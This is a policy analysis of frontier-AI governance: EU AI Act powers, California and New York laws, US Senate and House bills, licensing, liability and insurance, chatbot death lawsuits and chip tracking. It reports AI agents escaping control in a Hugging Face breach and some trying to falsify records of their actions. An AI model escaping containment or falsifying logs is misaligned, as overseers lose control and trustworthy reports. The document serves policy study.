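The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across society. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to qualify, though the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that this threshold is under review. Article 55, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, requires developers to test such a model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

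A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a standard way to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, a company writes a safety framework with its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses each model before release and sends the Commission's AI Office a report. The chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm and include two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for some other serious harms.

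Most of the relevant developers have signed the code, according to the European Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must show that it complies in some other way.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that it can fine a company just for refusing. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask for safeguards. The European Commission's *Article 93*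 also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply.

These powers have two limits. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but they don't need the Commission's permission to release the model, so an order to withdraw it would usually come after it was on sale. The order would also apply only to the EU market, so the developer could keep training the model and selling it elsewhere.

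The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks.

The EU AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts dispute whether the EU AI Act applies to those incidents. One difficulty is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market. That exclusion may cover the internal model behind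 most of the Hugging Face breach, but not GPT-5.6 Sol.

Enforcement will depend on staff as well as legal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030. The office has opened an anonymous inbox for people who work with the companies that make these models, which could help it find problems the companies don't report.

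Amendments adopted in July 2026 delayed the EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. These rules now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the European Commission's powers over frontier models.

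### California and New York

The two state laws are similar because New York rewrote much of its own to match California's.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
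| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on catastrophic risk; large developers must offer an anonymous channel | No section of its own, though general state employment law gives some protection |

The fines are tiny for the largest developers. At its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and $3 million, New York's maximum fine, in about 24 minutes. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had fines of $10 million and $30 million, but even the larger equals about four hours of Anthropic's revenue. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover equals 11 days' revenue for any company.

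California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face breach caused neither. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the July agents tried to falsify records of their actions, so OpenAI might have had to report the breach under that provision, but a company could argue for or against that reading.

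Reports under SB 53 go to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential and publishes an anonymised summary once a year. The law therefore does little to warn victims. OpenAI took 30 days to tell the Australian government about the intrusion it had found in its records, and SB 53 would not have required it to do so sooner.

### What disclosure has changed

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its May document on SB 53 and the EU code, is the clearest evidence that these laws have affected a company. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm, a far lower threshold than in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track.

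The practical change seems smaller. For biology and hacking, the upper two risk tiers closely match the High and Critical thresholds that OpenAI already had, so the lower definition of severe harm did not trigger safeguards any earlier. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and most of its tiers for loss of control provisional.

Disclosure laws may also discourage ambitious promises. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less there. OpenAI keeps the practices that go beyond the law in a separate document, its Preparedness Framework. This may have innocent reasons, but it is also what one would expect from a company limiting its legal exposure. SB 53 also allows a company to change its promises if it publishes the change and gives its reasons. Anthropic made its promise to pause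 conditional less than two months after the law took effect.

The duty to summarise training data had existed for a year when the requests went to more than 30 companies, which suggests that a duty to disclose has limited effect until someone enforces it. Some of those companies may not have had to comply yet, since models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. The AI Office could get some indication of whether the requests worked by counting how many of those companies now publish summaries.

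### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law that requires safety tests for frontier models. On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass a bill that would have created one. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

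Warner asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected, so the result is not evidence of how a full vote would have gone. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the differing state laws. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, doubted that companies heading for the largest stock-market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price.

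Thirteen days earlier, Rand Paul had blocked a bill from a fellow Republican, John Kennedy, that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced models. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). That is a fair criticism of a loosely worded bill, but a threshold like California's would exclude such software. Kennedy's bill also let the company decide whether to use the switch.

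Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. The bill would give the government more power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's models without having published its criteria.

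The bill would make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It might still allow another order like the one in June, since Commerce based that order on the fear that foreign military intelligence would use the models. The penalty for defying an emergency order, $10 million per violation per day, is about 5% of what Anthropic earns in a day. The threat of prosecution for wilful violations would probably be a stronger deterrent.

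The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private assessor to judge whether their safeguards were acceptable. The bill defines acceptable safeguards as those that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an expected-value test with no fixed limit on risk, so even a very dangerous model would pass if its assessor accepted a high enough estimate of the benefits.

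The bill's effect on state laws is not settled. The July text would have barred states from adding their own rules on disclosure, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of the month.

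Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, argued in December that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks but opposed a proposed three-year block on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI." *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported both views. The cost argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the California and New York laws put their main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and those duties are similar.

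Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). To override a veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 more votes in the House. AP reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

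### Licensing before release

Under a licensing system, a developer can't release a model until a public authority approves it. China has something close to this for chatbots. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. Officials can inspect the service, order corrections and suspend it. A national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse. Many of the listed dangers are political, such as undermining state power or "core socialist values". The measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so they would not cover an accident during training.

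Medicines and aircraft have the best-known licensing systems. An American drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people. It then runs trials, usually in three phases of increasing size, and submits the results. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within about a year. An aircraft maker has to show through analysis, ground tests and flights that a new design meets detailed safety rules, which usually takes five to nine years. In both industries, the company has to show that a product is safe enough before selling it.

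Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency for the most capable AI models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. A bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes fairly close to this. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, it would require developers to submit advanced systems for tests of weapons risk and loss of control before deployment, and would penalize those that didn't. Warner's 45-day review would be weaker unless the board could also refuse permission.

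The main argument for licensing is that fines come too late. No fine can undo a pandemic, and a company that expects to be bankrupt after a catastrophe has little reason to care about the size of the fine. Thalidomide is the standard example from medicine. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up the drug's approval in 1960 and 1961 because the evidence of safety was poor. In countries that allowed it, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies.

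Critics reply that delay does harm too. The United States tightened its drug rules in 1962, and the economist Sam Peltzman later estimated that this more than halved the number of new drugs introduced each year, although numbers also fell in countries that had not changed their rules. A year-long review would be very slow for AI, since OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after about two months. A short review is much easier to justify. If a year's delay does 1 unit of harm, a 45-day delay does about 0.12 units, so a 45-day review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a 100-unit catastrophe by more than 0.12 percentage points.

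Licensing can also protect established companies. If a licence cost a hypothetical $20 million, Anthropic could cover it with less than three hours' revenue, while a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million would have to spend a fifth of it. Exempting smaller developers would solve most of this problem, provided their models really are less dangerous.

A regulator may also come to depend on the industry it regulates. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and they did not fully understand its flight-control software. That software was later involved in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. AI regulators would probably rely on developers even more, because few people outside the companies have the necessary expertise.

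The hardest problem is deciding what evidence of safety a regulator should accept. A drug trial can show how often a medicine harms patients, but testers cannot currently certify that a frontier model is safe. A regulator that required proof of safety would therefore have to refuse every frontier model. If it instead approved every model with no known dangerous flaw, it would add little to the tests developers already run, though it could stop a company from releasing a model that had failed them.

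A licence for release would also not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. Medicine and aviation regulate testing too, and a company needs permission before its first human trial or a prototype's first flight. The equivalent for AI would be requiring permission to start a large training run or to give a new model tools and network access. A developer would then have to show that its containment worked before knowing exactly what the model could do.

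## Making developers pay for harm

Under liability law, a company compensates the people it harms, so it pays more when the damage is greater, whereas a regulator's fine usually has a fixed maximum and goes to the state. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm its models do has reason to adopt any safety measure that costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent.

### Negligence and strict liability

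Under negligence, victims have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed them. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. American law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. When more than one company is responsible, joint and several liability lets the victim claim the whole sum from any of them, and that company has to recover the others' shares. The victim can then get full compensation even if one of the companies is bankrupt.

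In *Policymaking in the Pause*, the Future of Life Institute asked for joint and several liability, and for strict liability covering both general-purpose AI and systems likely to perform critical functions. But it said developers should pay for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence rather than strict liability, because strict liability applies even to developers who were diligent.

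*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) makes the best argument for charging developers for harm. Negligence law requires only well-established precautions, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A developer that must pay for all the harm its AI causes has a reason to look for better precautions. Courts also would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field.

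Critics worry that strict liability would hold back useful products. Suppose a system earns its developer 3 units, gives other people 10 units of benefit and does 5 units of harm. Society gains 8 units, but a strictly liable developer would lose 2 and not release it. Weil would subsidise the benefits instead of excusing the harm, which works if a government can estimate the benefits. Geistfeld adds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health insurance, so a company's liability insurance covers the same injuries twice and customers pay for the duplication through higher prices.

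### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. It is worth $100 million to society, so the developer should adopt it. But a company with assets of $1 billion can't lose more than that, so to its owners the measure is worth only $10 million. They are $40 million better off without it. The measure would pay for itself only if the company had at least $5 billion to lose.

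*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers which AI developers could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could, but that many start-ups could not. Some of those start-ups have since become much larger. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, and the latest figure is more than $60 billion.

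Even the largest companies could not pay for the harm in the worst cases. If each life is valued at $10 million, a pandemic that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. That is about nine times the combined surplus (money held beyond expected payments) of American property and casualty insurers.

Trout also doubts that limited assets are the main problem. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because the race for market share and the founders' optimism matter more. If so, increasing the damages a company might owe won't deter executives who don't expect to owe any.

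### Compulsory insurance and nuclear-style pools

Compulsory insurance makes the company pay a premium now instead of a bill that may never come. In the example above, the safety measure cuts expected claims by $100 million. An insurer covering the whole $10 billion should therefore lower its premium by about that much, and the company would save a net $50 million by adopting the measure. Weil wants the required cover to increase with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer could not deploy the model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover itself.

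This gives insurers a job much like a licensing agency's, and they would have the same trouble judging whether a model is safe. They also have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. The history of insurance against cyberattacks offers evidence both for and against relying on insurers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, while Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, see that history as a warning. Trout mentions insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to tick boxes. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm.

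Trout proposes a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. This requirement would still depend on liability law. If victims have no claim against the developer, the insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to demand safeguards, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).

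Nuclear power has had such a system since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. An American reactor operator must buy about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute. Together these cover about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, instead of sharing joint and several liability with others.

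Pooling liability gives an industry a reason to police its members. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. The nuclear industry's own safety body once told a power company's board about warnings that the company's managers had ignored, which led to the removal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer.

Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so a cap on liability does little damage there. With AI, the threat of paying for the worst outcomes may be the main reason to prevent them. Trout argues that a cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to do less work, not more careful work. But society may want less of the work if it could kill millions of people. Members of a pool would also have to agree on which events count, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what an "AI incident" is.

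### Punitive damages for near misses

Since nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. Ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, so it awards each victim another $20 million in punitive damages.

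American courts would probably refuse to make such an award without new legislation. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the compensation. The jury would also have to estimate the 0.2%, although Weil points out that regulators have to make similar estimates before they have seen how a system fails.

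The incentive also depends on how often near misses happen. If only one such deployment in ten produces a near miss, a developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The court would have to multiply the award by ten to make up the difference. Weil accepts that the scheme fails if near misses are very unlikely.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and leave the larger danger in place. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen. The proposed remedy is to award the largest damages for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This is sensible, but it requires the jury to estimate another quantity that nobody knows how to measure.

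### What insurance covers today

Insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen by late 2025, such as false statements by chatbots, according to Trout. But few policies mentioned AI, and insurers were adding more exclusions. Verisk, which supplies standard wording to American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Start-ups including Armilla AI and Testudo have begun offering coverage to fill the gap, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI.

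The catastrophes that a compulsory insurance scheme would be meant to address are largely uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they also limit the payment for any single claim.

### Lawsuits over deaths

The main American cases are at an early stage, and the strongest precedent so far comes from a case that the parties settled.

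| Case | Main legal theories | Stage on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve suits over ChatGPT | Defective product, negligence, wrongful death | Coordinated in one San Francisco court since February |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Defective design, failure to warn | Settled in principle; the company is now bankrupt |
| California v. OpenAI | Public nuisance, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Filed on 16 November |
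| Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic | Unfair or deceptive practices | Subpoenas and demands for testimony |

In the ChatGPT suits, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to please its users and that it reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts as a result. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts five wrongful-death claims among eight of the cases, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four of the eight also argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a California law against deliberately encouraging or aiding suicide, but it will be hard to prove that the company acted deliberately. More suits have followed, including one in October over the death of a 15-year-old, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

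Product liability law covers products but not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". In *Garcia*, a mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims about the chatbot's design go ahead. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the ruling as a decision that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open. Both readings are understandable, because the judge did treat the app as a product, but only in deciding whether the case could continue. The judge also declined, at that stage, to rule that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output.

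Plaintiffs must also prove that the chatbot caused the death, even under strict liability. In the case of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Chat logs help the families by recording what the chatbot wrote, but they can't show what would have happened without it.

Developers may also use their contracts as a defence. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software companies still disclaim liability in the terms users accept, which makers of physical goods can no longer do. A disclaimer should be a weaker defence when the victim never used the software. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly supported his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates sued OpenAI, and in April 2026 a federal judge let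 the son's case continue alongside the mother's, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and staff, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In January, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, had agreed in principle to settle with five families. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reports that the settlements had still not been finalized or paid.

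The families now have to compete with other creditors. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that Disney will pay another $20 million for a technology licence, which brings the total from the sale and the licence to $44.7 million in cash. The company estimated its debts at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. The cash would cover between 45% and 89% of those debts if it all went to creditors, but the costs of the bankruptcy and any secured loans must be paid first. The families' best chance of compensation may be from Google, because the bankruptcy doesn't automatically end their claims against it.

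The sale could also harm users, because the buyer, a new company called Smirks and Pangs, would get adult users' chat histories, some of which mention self-harm or suicidal thoughts. State attorneys general object that the contract doesn't oblige the buyer to honour existing privacy policies or requests to delete data, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Stricter conditions would protect users but might lower the price and leave less for the families. The court will hear arguments about the sale on 7 and 8 December.

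### California's suit and the federal investigation

California is suing OpenAI over the July breach at Hugging Face and other incidents in which its agents escaped control, at least 80 by the state's count. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable danger to the community, and misled people about its safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up its profits from the risky practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

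Of these cases, this one is the closest to Weil's near misses. The breach did limited damage, so an ordinary claim for compensation would be small, but a nuisance claim lets the state act on the danger itself. California courts have accepted a similar theory against makers of lead paint. But Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against an opioid maker in 2021.

The order may matter more than the penalties. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, or $200,000 if the court counts each of the 80 incidents once. The court could count many more violations, such as one for each person OpenAI misled. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

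Other states are suing over ChatGPT's effects on users. Florida's suit, filed in June, includes claims for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and names Altman as a defendant, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Eight states filed coordinated suits in October.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, and Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can order the company to change its conduct, then seek fines if the company breaks the order.

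### Europe's new product rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove that an AI system had harmed them. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, and the European Parliament did not challenge the decision.

The EU has kept a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. EU countries have until that date to write it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and holds the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes proof too difficult, they can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract, and those responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally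 liable. European law will therefore soon contain much of what the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023.

The directive would help a family like the Raines more than a company like Hugging Face. It covers death and medically recognised psychological harm, but only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial losses. It also doesn't cover research models that developers have never put on the market. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. The defence could leave a large gap for AI, since developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does.

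### The harms liability can deter

Liability should work best when a victim can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay. Character.AI restricted open-ended chats for minors after families sued, although it also faced pressure from regulators and bad publicity. Customers can punish a company for a bad product by leaving, so liability probably adds the most deterrence when the victims are outsiders, such as the owners of a hacked server.

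Liability is weak against catastrophe partly because the company couldn't pay and, as Weil notes, the courts might no longer be working. In other cases, nobody could trace the harm to the right company. Weil gives the example of Chinese laboratories learning from an open-weight model that Meta published. Their progress pushes OpenAI to hurry, and OpenAI releases something dangerous. No court would hold Meta liable for that. Even Weil, who wants liability to be the centre of AI governance, thinks open-weight models may need direct regulation and developers may need government help to protect their models from foreign states.

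## Tracking chips and verifying a pause

Courts act only after something has gone wrong, and they can't easily make a foreign laboratory pay damages. Governments could act earlier by controlling compute, because developers need a great deal of it to build a dangerous model. The same controls could help countries check whether a rival is keeping a promise to pause.

### Why compute is the easiest input to watch

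Building a frontier model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Anyone with access can copy a dataset or an algorithm onto a small drive, but chips have to be manufactured. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Developers install the chips by the thousand in data centres, which are visible from the air and need a lot of electricity.

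Suppose a chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what developers get from an Nvidia H100. In 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), it completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 32,000 would cost about $1 billion. The table assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

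| Training run (operations) | Chips needed for 90 days | Cost of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | $1 billion | 45 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | $100 million | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 320 | $10 million | 0.45 megawatts |

Compute is easy to monitor only as long as dangerous training runs are large. The largest run uses as much electricity as about 37,000 American homes, which is hard to hide, but the smallest would fit in about ten server racks.

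### Tools in force and tools still on paper

| Tool | Status | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting thresholds | In force in the EU (10^25) and California (10^26) | Under-report the size of a run |
| Customer checks by cloud firms | The US proposed a rule in 2024 | Rent through a shell company |
| Export licences | In force in the US | Buy through a third country |
| Location checks on chips | Optional software exists; a bill would make checks compulsory | Disable the check |
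| Inspection of data centres | Proposed | Use a site the inspectors don't know about |

The EU AI Act gives developers two weeks to send the European Commission the required notice. Both the EU and California rely on the developer's own count, and neither makes data-centre owners report what customers are training. A 2023 order by President Biden required owners of very large computing clusters to file reports, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

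A threshold can also determine which models need closer examination. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed requiring outside testing for models above some amount of compute. A rough threshold is good enough here, because crossing it only triggers a test.

Developers can rent chips instead of buying them, so cloud companies would have to know who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

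The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It has since approved some sales, including sales of Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A licence covers a sale to a named buyer, but regulators can't tell from it where the chip is a year later.

Location checks are meant to fill that gap. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device. Also, a chip that doesn't reply might be in China or just switched off. Nvidia has developed location software that customers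 can choose to install.

Amodei supports three chip bills, which Mowshowitz (2026) names in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as Chip Security, AI Overwatch and MATCH. Chip Security would require location checks on exported chips, AI Overwatch would give Congress a say over sales to China, and MATCH would press allied countries to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment.

### How much smuggling there is

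The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If one developer had 140,000 H100s, it could do four training runs of 10^26 operations at once. With 10,000, one run would take about nine and a half months.

Prosecutions confirm that chips are smuggled but don't show how many. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia, and alleged that they had set up dummy servers to fool inspectors. If so, an inspector who only counts boxes can miss a diversion, and would need to check serial numbers and switch the machines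 on.

Export controls also make a joint pause harder to verify. China has little reason to let foreigners count its chips while the United States is trying to limit how many it gets. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip supply chain, which would be much harder for outsiders to track.

### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement and lists 71,390 signatures on its website. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that stays in place until two conditions are met:

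1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. That describes the aim fairly, but until both conditions hold, the effect on a developer would be the same as a ban.

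The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus or how many dissenters would be too many. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that in the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from this that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because a person can want some regulation and still want to get there first.

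### What the company leaders said in 2026

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress on 12 September 2026, and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, added that the details still needed work. None of them called for an unconditional halt.

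| Company | What its leaders support | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Slower improvement in what models can do | Democracies must not slow by more than US companies' lead over authoritarian states |
| OpenAI | Slowing or stopping work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard | Going ahead "would pose an unacceptable safety risk" |
| Google DeepMind | A standards body that tests models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown | The risks become severe |

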